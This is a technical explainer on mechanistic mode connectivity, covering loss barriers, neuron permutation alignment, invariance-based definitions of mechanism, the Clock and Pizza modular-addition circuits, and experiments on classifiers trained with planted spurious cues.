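# Mechanistic mode connectivity: do loss barriers separate neural networks that use different mechanisms?

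## What are a mode, a linear path and a loss barrier?

Research on mechanistic mode connectivity studies how the positions of trained neural networks in the space of their weights relate to the input features the networks use. Its standard example is a pair of image classifiers that are equally accurate on ordinary test photographs. One relies on the shape of the object and the other on the background. The second recognizes a boat by the water around it, so it would probably fail on a picture of a boat in a parking lot.

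If the two classifiers have the same architecture, each can be written as a list of numbers of the same length, so one can gradually change the first list into the second and test the network at every step. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether performance stays good along some route between the two networks, and whether that route is less simple because the networks rely on different things. They use "mechanism" to mean roughly the set of input attributes on which a network's predictions depend.

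### The loss, its minimizers and the paths between them

A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is an input and θ is the list of weights, a point in a space that often has millions of dimensions. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on a given dataset. For a classifier, it is usually the average over the examples of a penalty that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. With the dataset and architecture fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, and researchers call this function of the weights a loss landscape. Training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes small steps through this landscape, each of which lowers the loss on a random batch of examples.

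Lubana and colleagues call θ a minimizer if L(θ) is below some small number ε. A minimizer is also called a mode. A large network has a great many of them, including the shape classifier and the background classifier.

The simplest route between minimizers θ₁ and θ₂ is the linear path,

γ(t) = (1−t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

At t = 0.5, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks. This is different from averaging the networks' predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two good networks can therefore produce a useless one.

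A quadratic path has one more ingredient, a third set of weights θ₁₂ that bends the route:

γ(t) = (1−t)²θ₁ + 2t(1−t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) train the middle point θ₁₂ in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. They hold both ends fixed, draw a random t, compute the loss of the network at that position on the curve, and take a gradient step that changes only θ₁₂. They repeat this until the loss is low along the whole curve. If θ₁₂ is the average of θ₁ and θ₂, the formula reduces to the straight line, so the quadratic family includes the linear path. Because θ₁₂ is trained, the curve depends on the data used to find it, and a low loss along it on one dataset doesn't guarantee a low loss on another.

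A loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the path exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. For the linear path, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, use a definition that amounts to

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over t of { L((1−t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − [(1−t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)] }.

Take invented losses of 0.10 and 0.30 at the two ends, and measure at three points in between:

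| t | Loss on the path | Weighted average of the end losses | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The barrier is 1.00, at t = 0.75, though it could be slightly higher on a finer grid. Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is about zero.

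Papers define the barrier in different ways. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) use the error rate instead of the loss, and subtract the plain mean of the two ends from the highest point on the path. Applied to the table, the same subtraction gives 1.25 − 0.20 = 1.05. The choice of mean matters more when the path is a steady slope between unequal ends. If the loss rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.30, the barrier is 0.10 by the plain mean and zero by the weighted mean, which is why Entezari and colleagues say they prefer the weighted mean.

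Researchers also measure barriers differently. Frankle and colleagues test 30 evenly spaced points and treat an increase in error below 2% as no barrier. Entezari and colleagues test only the midpoint, because in their experiments the value there was within 0.0001 of the maximum. Testing only the midpoint suits pairs trained in the same way, but it would understate the barrier in the table, where the peak is off center. The peak may well be off center for a pair with different mechanisms too.

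### Why the order of the neurons matters

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, suppose networks A and B each have inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden relu neurons, where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. In network A, the first neuron computes relu(x₁), the second computes relu(x₂), and the output is the first minus the second. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match, so it gives the same output as A on every input. If we average their weights, both hidden neurons compute relu((x₁ + x₂)/2) and both output weights become (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network returns zero for every input.

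The same freedom exists in every layer of an ordinary network. Write a hidden layer as σ(Wx + b), where W and b are its weights and biases and σ applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and let V be the weights of the next layer. A permutation matrix P reorders the neurons. Its transpose Pᵀ undoes the reordering, so PᵀP is the identity, and because σ treats every neuron alike it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it. Hence

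Vσ(Wx + b) = VPᵀPσ(Wx + b) = (VPᵀ)σ(PWx + Pb).

The right-hand side is a network with different weights but the same output. The neurons in a layer of h can be ordered in h! ways, which is more than 3.6 million for a layer of ten. SGD is equally likely to arrive at any of these orderings, so two networks trained from different random weights will almost never have their neurons in matching order.

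For that reason, researchers align two networks before averaging them. Lubana and colleagues adopt a method that feeds the same images to both networks, pairs the first-layer neurons whose activations match best, reorders one network to fit, and then repeats the process for the next layer. The method is greedy because finding the best permutation for the whole network at once is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. If a barrier disappears after alignment, it was due only to the order of the neurons, but a barrier that remains is harder to interpret because the search may have missed a better permutation.

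Networks with ReLU neurons have a rescaling symmetry as well as a permutation symmetry. You can multiply the weights going into a neuron by a positive constant and divide the outgoing weights by the same constant without changing the network's output. Entezari and colleagues set rescaling aside, arguing that SGD tends to settle on balanced weights, whereas it is equally likely to reach any ordering of the neurons.

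### From curved paths to the permutation conjecture

Two groups independently introduced mode connectivity in 2018, when they found curved paths of low loss between separately trained image classifiers. Garipov and colleagues found that a path with one bend was enough. Along the straight line between networks, test error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rose to 90% for one architecture, the level of random guessing, and to 80% and 66% for two others. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, connected two minimizers with a chain of intermediate networks. They used gradient descent to lower the loss of each network, moving it only at right angles to the chain, until no high point remained. They concluded that minimizers are better seen as points on one connected surface of low loss than as the bottoms of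 separate valleys.

If almost any two minimizers have a curved low-loss path between them, we learn little about a particular pair by finding one. The straight line is a stricter test. Frankle and colleagues copied a network partway through training, trained both copies to the end with the examples in different random orders, and measured the error along the line between the results. When the copies were made at the very start, the error on the line rose to chance level, except in the smallest network. There was no barrier when the copies were made after 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or after 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. To check whether this was only because late copies have less time to drift apart, the group repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a full training run after the split, and the result did not change.

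Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found the same thing for fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on new data. Two networks fine-tuned from one ImageNet checkpoint had no barrier between them, but two networks trained on the new data from random weights had one, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs also made similar mistakes and had much more similar internal features. The paper describes such a pair as lying in one basin, a region of weight space where the straight lines between networks have no barriers. Its formal definition also requires the loss to rise just outside the region.

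Entezari and colleagues proposed that most barriers between networks with no shared training come from neuron order alone. They conjectured that if networks are wide enough, SGD solutions will very probably have no barrier between them after a suitable permutation of their neurons. They call the conjecture bold, and their support for it was indirect. They proved it only for untrained, randomly initialized networks with a single, very wide hidden layer. Searching all permutations of a real network was infeasible, so they took single trained networks, shuffled their neurons at random, and checked whether the barriers between the shuffled copies resembled those between separately trained networks. Across more than 3,000 networks, they largely did. This is what one would expect if the conjecture were true, but the experiments did not find the permutations that would remove the barriers.

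The alignment algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) removed the barrier between large, separately trained ResNets in seconds to minutes. They failed on narrow networks, and width has remained the limiting condition. However, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, by Zhan, Li and Wu, found that in two-layer ReLU networks, the barrier left after alignment by permutation does not shrink steadily as the network widens.

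Experiments that align networks two at a time show that each pair has a permutation that works, but not that each network has one permutation that works with all the others at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) draws this distinction. Only the second claim would put all the networks into a single basin, and the paper's best evidence for it comes from sets of three networks, where the barriers between networks fell as width grew.

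Recent work on language models is consistent with earlier findings. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 models and found a substantial barrier on the straight line between them, but constructed low-loss paths around it, even between models trained with different optimizers. They summarize the field as finding that linear connectivity typically fails on raw weights and often appears once one accounts for symmetries.

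### Same data, same attributes

Nearly all of the early studies compared two networks trained on the same data, and in the rest the data differed only slightly. Frankle and colleagues mention one earlier case in which two networks were trained on separate portions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but both portions contained the same kind of image with the same clues to the label.

Lubana and colleagues object that this literature ignored mechanism. Nobody had controlled which attributes the networks used, and there is reason to think they mostly used the same ones. The networks were not copies of one another, though, since any two minimizers among the ResNets and DenseNets of Draxler and colleagues shared at most 70% of their misclassified images.

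A spurious cue is an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Backgrounds are the usual example in vision, because photos of boats usually show water and photos of cows usually show grass. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, describe an example in text. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a classifier can do well on the standard data by checking whether the two use the same words. Such a classifier will wrongly accept that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat."

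When several attributes predict the label, networks tend to learn the one that separates the classes with the simplest rule, a tendency called simplicity bias. A plausible explanation is that learning this attribute reduces the loss fastest, so the weights that detect it grow first. Once they classify most training examples correctly, the loss and its gradients are small, so the network has little gradient left for learning a harder attribute such as shape. The bias is strong enough that researchers can use it to choose which attribute a network relies on. Lubana and colleagues placed a 3×3-pixel box in each CIFAR-10 image, at a position that depended on the label, and networks trained with a high correlation between box and label came to rely on the box alone.

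Two networks trained on the same dataset are therefore likely to settle on the same easy attribute, even if they start from different random weights. Training them this way would rarely produce both a shape classifier and a background classifier, so we can't infer whether those two would connect after alignment from a finding that separately trained networks do. Lubana and colleagues had to create the difference deliberately, by training one network on images with the cue and another on images without it.

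## When do two networks count as using the same mechanism?

Lubana and colleagues change one attribute of the inputs at a time and check whether each network's loss goes up. They count two networks as mechanistically similar if both losses go up under the same changes. The definition does not involve neurons or weights, so it differs from what most interpretability researchers now mean by a mechanism.

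### From attributes to invariances

The definition starts from a simplified model of how images are generated. A generator G turns a list of attributes z = (z₁, …, z_m), such as the object's shape, the background and the lighting, into an image x and its label y. Lubana and colleagues assume that the attributes are statistically independent and that the image part of the generator, G_X, is invertible, so each image comes from exactly one list of attributes.

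A unit intervention resets one attribute to a chosen value α and leaves the others alone. To apply it to an existing image, one recovers the image's attributes, resets attribute i, and generates the image again:

E(x; Aᵢ^α) = G_X(Aᵢ^α(G_X⁻¹(x))).

The result is a counterfactual input, for example the same boat in the same light, but in a parking lot. Doing this to every image gives a counterfactual dataset, in which each image keeps its old label. A network is invariant to the intervention if its loss on the original data equals its average loss over the possible values of α:

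L(f(D; θ)) = mean over α of L(f(E(D; Aᵢ^α); θ)).

Write I(θ) for the set of interventions to which the network is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

Suppose three classifiers tell boats from cars, and in the training photographs every boat is on water and every car is on a road. The sail classifier checks whether the top of the object is a sail or a roof. The hull classifier checks whether the bottom is a hull or wheels. The background classifier checks for water. Let the loss be 0.05 on a correct answer and 3.95 on a wrong one. Resetting one of these attributes at random gives the wrong value half the time, so a classifier that relies on that attribute has an average loss of 2.00.

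| Classifier | Original data | Background reset | Shape reset | Invariant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.00 | background |
| Hull | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.00 | background |
| Background | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.05 | shape |

The sail and hull classifiers are mechanistically similar, and the background classifier is dissimilar to both. An older way to compare networks is to count the examples on which their predictions differ. The sail and hull classifiers could look quite different by that count, because a photograph may hide the sail of one boat and the hull of another. Lubana and colleagues prefer to count interventions because they are interested in what happens when the data change.

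### Why each intervention must change one attribute

Ten attributes can be reset in 1,023 different combinations, but Lubana and colleagues argue that ten tests, one per attribute, are enough. According to their Proposition 1, a network that is invariant to each of two unit interventions is also invariant to both together, while a network that is invariant to only one of them is not invariant to the pair.

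The second half would fail if an intervention could change several attributes at once. In the paper's example, a network is sensitive only to rotation. One intervention turns the object clockwise and changes an attribute the network ignores. Another turns the object back by the same angle and changes a different ignored attribute. Either intervention alone changes the network's prediction, but together they restore the object's orientation, so the prediction stays the same. This can't happen if each intervention resets only one attribute and no two interventions reset the same one.

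Separate attributes prevent this cancellation even if they are statistically dependent. Assuming independence would be awkward, because if shape fixes the label and the background is independent of shape, the background cannot predict the label and there is no spurious cue to study. Lubana and colleagues deliberately tie the cue to the label in their experiments.

When attributes are correlated, testing them one at a time can fail to reveal which ones a network uses. Suppose six attributes all agree with the label in the training data. One network takes a majority vote of the first three, and another takes a majority vote of the last three. If you reset any single attribute, both networks still answer correctly, because at least two correct votes remain. Both are therefore invariant to all six interventions and count as mechanistically similar, although they use no attribute in common. Resetting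 two of a network's three attributes together raises its loss, contrary to the proposition. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an intervention leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, including inputs that another intervention has already altered, whereas the definition only compares average losses on the original dataset and on one altered copy. If the attributes were independent, the data would include images on which the votes split, and resetting one attribute would change the outcome for some of them.

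### Applying the definition to real networks

Whether two networks count as mechanistically similar also depends on which attributes we list. If we split "shape" into "top of the object" and "bottom of the object", the sail classifier is invariant to changes at the bottom and the hull classifier to changes at the top, so they are no longer similar. The definition doesn't determine which list is right. Lubana and colleagues recommend choosing changes that match the weaknesses relevant to the task, which is sensible but makes mechanistic similarity depend on which weaknesses we are concerned about.

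Real networks also vary in how sensitive they are to a cue. In the experiments with a small box as the cue, one group of networks averaged 75.7% accuracy on images without the box, 98.4% with it, and 23.6% with the box in a random place. Another group averaged 67.2%, 95.4% and 49.6%. Moving the box to a random place lowers the first group's accuracy by about 75 points and the second's by about 46, but the definition classes both groups simply as not invariant to the box. Exact invariance hardly ever occurs. Lubana and colleagues describe a third group as completely invariant to the cue, though its accuracies in the same three conditions were 74.1%, 71.5% and 73.4%. That description is fair, but it relies on a tolerance that the definition doesn't include, and a stricter tolerance could change the answer.

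Comparing mechanisms also requires changing one attribute of an image without changing the others. This is easy when the attribute is a box that the researcher pasted in and can move or delete. It is much harder to replace the water around a real boat without altering the boat's reflection, outline or lighting. Lubana and colleagues leave natural images to future work with generative models. Even in their datasets, they test whether a network uses the object by replacing the whole underlying photograph, which changes shape, color, texture and background together, so in practice they separate only the cue from everything else.

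### Mechanistic connectivity

Lubana and colleagues extend the definition from single networks to paths. Two minimizers are mechanistically connected along a path if, on every counterfactual dataset, both are minimizers and the path has no barrier.

Dissimilar networks fail this condition by definition. In the table, the background classifier has a loss of 2.00 once the background is reset, so it is not a minimizer on that dataset, whichever path is chosen. Lubana and colleagues list among their findings that dissimilar networks are never mechanistically connected, but this restates the definition, so no experiment could have contradicted it.

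Read literally, the condition is stricter still. The sail and hull classifiers both have a loss of 2.00 when shape is reset, so they are not mechanistically connected, even though they are similar. Any classifier fails if something it relies on is on the list. The paper also describes the condition more loosely, as a path along which loss on the counterfactual datasets does not increase. But if the path only has to avoid a barrier, measured against the weighted average of the losses at its ends, a steady climb from 0.05 to 2.00 passes, so even the sail and background classifiers could qualify. Plotting the loss along the path on each counterfactual dataset is more informative than asking whether the pair meets the definition.

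### Two algorithms for one sum

The invariance test is behavioral, since it uses only inputs and outputs to determine what a network responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts evaluating behavior with the field's study of internal representations and computations. The internal counterpart of a mechanism is a circuit, the set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

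The two notions differ most clearly in modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, so that the count returns to 0 after 58. They used 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. About a third of the one-layer networks learned to represent each number a as a point on a circle at angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The paper identifies two ways of computing the sum from these points.

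The Clock algorithm adds the angles. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points, using identities such as cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a+b)), and gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can supply the multiplication.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

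cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)),

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle. The network only has to work out which line it is on, much as if the disc were cut into slices. It can do this with absolute values, which relu neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Doubling the angle in this way gives the same answer at both ends of a line. The score for c is now

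|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both equal 1. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of 10 and 3, which are 300° and 90°, and gets 30°, or one o'clock. The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15° and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is in the opposite direction, at 195°, but doubling either angle gives 30°. This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the center, although the sums differ. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, while with three circles it was 91.4%.

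The extra factor in the Pizza score makes the network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle, which can be used to distinguish the algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured this effect with a number that is low if the gap between a and b explains most of the variation in the correct answer's score. It was 0.17 for a network whose attention they had fixed as constant and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each input. The responses were almost identical in the constant-attention network (99.37% similarity), as expected for the Pizza algorithm, but only 33.36% similar in the network with ordinary attention.

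The paper does not test invariances in the sense of Lubana and colleagues, but the result can be worked out. If the attributes are a and b, resetting either one while keeping the old label makes both networks wrong. If the attributes are instead the sum and difference of each pair, resetting the sum also makes both networks wrong. Resetting the difference at random only exchanges pairs that have the same sum, so each network's average loss over the full set of pairs stays the same. A Clock network and a Pizza network are therefore mechanistically similar with either choice of attributes.

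The interpolation in Zhong and colleagues' paper is part of the architecture, not a path between trained weights. They blended the attention matrix with a constant matrix in a fixed proportion and trained a new network from scratch for each proportion. Their standard Clock and Pizza networks therefore have different architectures, and the loss along a line between their weights would depend on which architecture was used to compute it. They did obtain a Pizza network with ordinary attention after several tries, using a much wider network, so a fair comparison may be possible.

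### Are they really two algorithms?

More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) disputed that the two networks differ in any important way. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they treat Clock and Pizza as two versions of one more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number below 91 from its remainders after dividing by 7 and 13. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number on which the groups agree. The paper compares Clock and Pizza to two implementations of the same search algorithm, one using a linked list and the other a queue.

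In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later paper from largely the same group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, looking at the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in these inputs, and the points formed the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. The neurons of the Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which was supposed to be a sign of a Pizza.

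This weakens the pair as an example of different algorithms, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in scores and gradients still need an explanation. Whether those differences amount to two algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes, so the circuit-level notion has a problem similar to the one with the attribute list.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept this and define sameness relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Their example is also cleaner, because they wrote the algorithms themselves. Each algorithm decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks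 were at least 96% accurate.

To compare two networks, Sun and Toneva alter components of one that play no part in the task, which gives a variant with the same algorithm. They then check whether the variant's internal representations are closer to those of the original than to those of the other network. If they can't tell, the two networks probably share an algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more similar, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting scored 0.01 against counting. So the method detects a difference that barely shows in accuracy.

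### What "computing the same way" requires

Invariances are the right thing to measure if you want to know whether a classifier will fail on a boat in a parking lot. What matters for that question is whether the classifier's answer depends on the presence of water, regardless of how it detects the water.

Different invariances are good evidence that two networks compute differently. If one network's loss rises when the background changes and the other's does not, they must compute something different on those images, whatever their circuits look like. But networks can share invariances and still compute differently, as the sorting and counting networks show. Shared invariances are therefore weak evidence of the same computation, and weaker still if the list of attributes is short. For instance, a backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a network's output when a particular trigger appears,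 and it will go unnoticed if the trigger is not on the list. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) make this objection to behavioral comparisons in general, and propose comparing weights directly in a way that ignores symmetries such as neuron order. Their measure applies only to a special class of tensor-based models.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks have different invariances if a loss barrier between them remains after they are aligned. Clock and Pizza networks have the same invariances, so such a barrier between a Clock network and a Pizza network of the same architecture would be a counterexample.

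## Are networks that rely on a spurious cue connected to networks that ignore it?

Lubana and colleagues looked for low-loss paths between image classifiers trained with a spurious cue and classifiers trained without it. They found curved paths but no straight ones, and aligning the networks' neurons did not remove the loss barrier on the straight path.

### Three datasets with a planted cue

The experiments use three datasets, each with an added attribute that is much easier to learn than the object in the picture. The first adds a 3×3-pixel box to each CIFAR-10 image, and the position of the box gives the class. The second adds a box to each CIFAR-100 image. The color of the box gives the first digit of the two-digit class number and its position gives the second, so a network needs both to identify the class from the box. The third, Dominoes, attaches a Fashion-MNIST image, a small grayscale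 picture of a piece of clothing, to each CIFAR-10 image with the same class number. An airplane, for example, comes with a T-shirt.

Lubana and colleagues varied the share of training images that contain the cue, a box that always indicates the correct class during training. If the share is 60%, the first 60% of the images in each class have a box and the rest are plain. When every image has a box, the network can ignore the object. At lower shares it must also classify the plain images, so it probably learns to use the box where there is one and the object where there isn't. The accuracies in the previous section fit this pattern, although those networks had also received some further training on plain images.

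They used VGG-13, which is a stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet-18, which adds connections that skip over layers. For each dataset and architecture, they trained a cue network on the images with cues and a plain network on the original images. They trained each network for 100 passes through the data, without the random cropping and flipping that usually makes image classifiers more robust.

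Four versions of the test images show which attribute a network follows. For CIFAR-10 with a box, one would expect roughly these accuracies:

| Test images | Change | Network that follows only the box | Network that ignores the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | None | High | High |
| Without cue | Box removed | About 10% | High |
| Randomized cue | Box moved to a random place | About 10% | High |
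| Randomized image | Photograph replaced, box and label kept | High | About 10% |

A high accuracy in the last row is a bad sign, because only the box still agrees with the label.

### Straight and curved paths

Lubana and colleagues compared four paths between each cue network and plain network. Two were straight lines, one between the original networks and one drawn after they reordered the cue network's neurons to match the plain network's. The other two were quadratic paths, one with its middle point trained on images with the cue and the other on images without it. The researchers plotted accuracy and loss along the paths but gave no table of barrier heights, so the findings are mainly qualitative.

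Both straight lines between the networks crossed a loss barrier. To align the neurons, they compared the two networks' activations on plain images. They also tried images with the cue, in what they call minimal experiments, and noticed no difference. They suspect that the choice doesn't matter because the network that ignores the cue has the same activations either way, so the target of the matching is unchanged. However, the activations of the network that relies on the cue do change. A neuron that responds only to the box cue is inactive on plain images, so the algorithm has nothing to match it by. The brief trial with cue images is weak evidence that this problem was not the main cause of the barrier.

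Quadratic paths were easy to find. A path trained on images with the box cue has low loss on such images all the way from the plain network to the cue network. Somewhere along the path the networks start to rely on the box, but the loss stays low because the box and the object both indicate the correct label.

The same path fails on the counterfactual datasets. Some of this failure is unavoidable, because the cue network does badly when the box is in a random place. A failure on plain images would be more informative when only some of the training images had contained a box, because the networks at both ends can then classify plain images reasonably well. The paper's discussion doesn't separate these two kinds of failure and attributes both to the dependence of a quadratic path on the data used to find it.

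Later work suggests that the curved paths are unsurprising. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) introduced a method that joins separately trained classifiers without reordering their neurons. The method moves a few layers of one network toward the other, trains the result until its loss is low again, and repeats. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended it to an image generator and a model that matches images with captions. Although the two papers cover new architectures, they provide no new evidence about networks with different mechanisms, because both use networks trained on the same data from different random weights.

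### Does a low-loss path always exist?

Lubana and colleagues also state, in their Proposition 2, that if networks have enough neurons, a continuous path without a barrier joins any two minimizers of the loss on a dataset, even if the two use completely different mechanisms. The path may be very complicated. They derive the proposition from a theorem about neuron order and mention a second theorem as a similar result. The first theorem doesn't support the proposition, but the second does under demanding conditions.

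The first comes from Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They start with the smallest network that reaches zero loss. Reordering its neurons gives other networks with zero loss. These networks are isolated points in weight space, but adding one neuron to each layer connects them. The connecting path starts from a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, and a spare neuron whose outgoing weight is zero.

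1. Change the spare neuron's incoming weights gradually to w. The output stays the same because the spare neuron's outgoing weight is zero.
2. Both neurons now compute the same thing. Shift the outgoing weight from the first neuron to the spare one, keeping the sum equal to a.
3. The first neuron now has an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights can change freely.

The two neurons have swapped places without any change in loss. Any reordering is a series of such swaps, so a zero-loss path connects all the orderings.

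Every network on this path computes the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, accordingly describes the theorem as merging functionally identical copies. Connecting networks with different mechanisms would also require a proof that every zero-loss network lies on the same connected set. Şimşek and colleagues prove this only for networks with one hidden layer, certain smooth activation functions, and unlimited data covering every possible input. They also assume that the smallest zero-loss network is unique apart from the order of its neurons. But all networks with zero loss on every possible input compute the same function. A shape classifier and a background classifier disagree about the boat in the parking lot, so at least one of them has a positive loss there and the theorem doesn't apply to the pair.

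Lubana and colleagues argue that the theorem also applies to networks that use different mechanisms, because its proof does not depend on the distribution of the data. However, the second half of the theorem requires the data to cover all inputs. It can fail for a finite dataset, and Şimşek and colleagues themselves mention an example, from Kuditipudi and others, of a network that has more neurons than it needs but whose minimizers are still isolated.

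The second theorem does allow for different mechanisms. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) considers fully connected networks trained on N examples, with at least N + 1 neurons in the first hidden layer and progressively fewer in the layers after that. The activation function must be strictly monotonic and take every real value, as leaky ReLU does. Any two such networks with a training loss below a given level are connected by a path that stays below that level. An earlier version, in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019), needed 2N neurons in the first hidden layer. Neither version restricts what the networks do on inputs outside the training set, so one may rely on shape and the other on background.

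The proof uses a spare neuron again. Each first-layer neuron produces a list of N numbers, one for each training example. With N + 1 neurons, at least one list is a weighted sum of the others. The other neurons can therefore replace that neuron's contribution, so its weights can be changed to match those of a first-layer neuron in the other network. Repeating this makes the two networks' first layers identical, and the 2019 theorem then gives a path for the remaining layers.

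This requires a very wide network. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the first layer would need 50,001 neurons. VGG-13 and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks with far fewer, and ordinary ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so it fails the condition on the activation function. Nguyen also shows that a network with one hidden layer of N neurons can have disconnected minimizers on some datasets. The disconnected networks in that proof compute the same function and differ only by two swapped neurons. For networks of practical size, the evidence for curved paths between different mechanisms therefore comes from the experiments.

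### Is the barrier due to the mechanism?

A barrier between a cue network and a plain network does not by itself show that the difference in mechanism caused it. A control would test whether two cue networks, or two plain networks, also have a barrier when trained and aligned in the same way. Lubana and colleagues describe no such control for their image classifiers, although they include one for a small network on artificial data.

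The control matters because alignment often fails even when both networks learn from the same data. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and aligned them. Large barriers remained at the standard width and at twice that width. They note that alignment first succeeded in networks 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline. A standard ResNet-18 has 64 channels in its first layer, four times the 16 in a standard ResNet-20. The comparison is rough because the two networks also differ in other ways, but it puts ResNet-18 well below the widths at which alignment first worked. Some of the barrier that Lubana and colleagues measured might therefore also appear between two plain networks.

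Yao and colleagues note that averaging two independently trained networks gives a network with less variance in each layer than either original, and they rescale the layers to correct for this. Good alignment should reduce this drop in variance but may not eliminate it.

The two networks also differ in what they have seen. The plain network has never encountered a box or an attached picture of clothing, so it may react to the cue's presence even if it doesn't use the cue to choose a label. Lubana and colleagues give accuracies that show this for ResNet-18 networks trained on only 2,500 plain images:

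| Dataset | Without cue | With cue | Randomized cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with box | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-100 with box | 16.5% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Dominoes | 48.5% | 31% | 31% |

Adding a box barely changes accuracy, but adding a picture of clothing lowers it by 17.5 points, whether or not the clothing matches the label. A plain network trained on all the images might be less affected, but on Dominoes at least, the two networks probably differ in more than which attribute they use. A cleaner comparison would train the second network on images in which the cue is present but random. Both networks would then be trained on images with the cue, but it would help only one of them predict the label.

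These gaps also limit what we can conclude about the permutation conjecture, that wide enough networks trained by SGD have no barrier after alignment. When SGD trains on images with a box, it usually finds a network that follows the box, so the plain network isn't a typical solution for those images, even though its loss on them is low. The result therefore suggests a limit on how far the conjecture extends and does not contradict it. If the conjecture covers any two minimizers that SGD can reach, whatever the training data, the pair could be a counterexample, but only if the networks are wide enough and no other permutation removes the barrier, and the experiments don't establish either condition.

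The image experiments find barriers between networks that use different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues conjecture the converse, that a barrier implies different mechanisms. A counterexample would be two networks that use the same mechanisms but have a barrier between them, so comparing cue networks with plain networks can't produce one, though the missing control could. The narrow ResNet-20 pairs are possible counterexamples, since networks trained on the same data probably rely on similar attributes. However, the alignment algorithm may have missed a better permutation, and training on the same data doesn't guarantee the same invariances.

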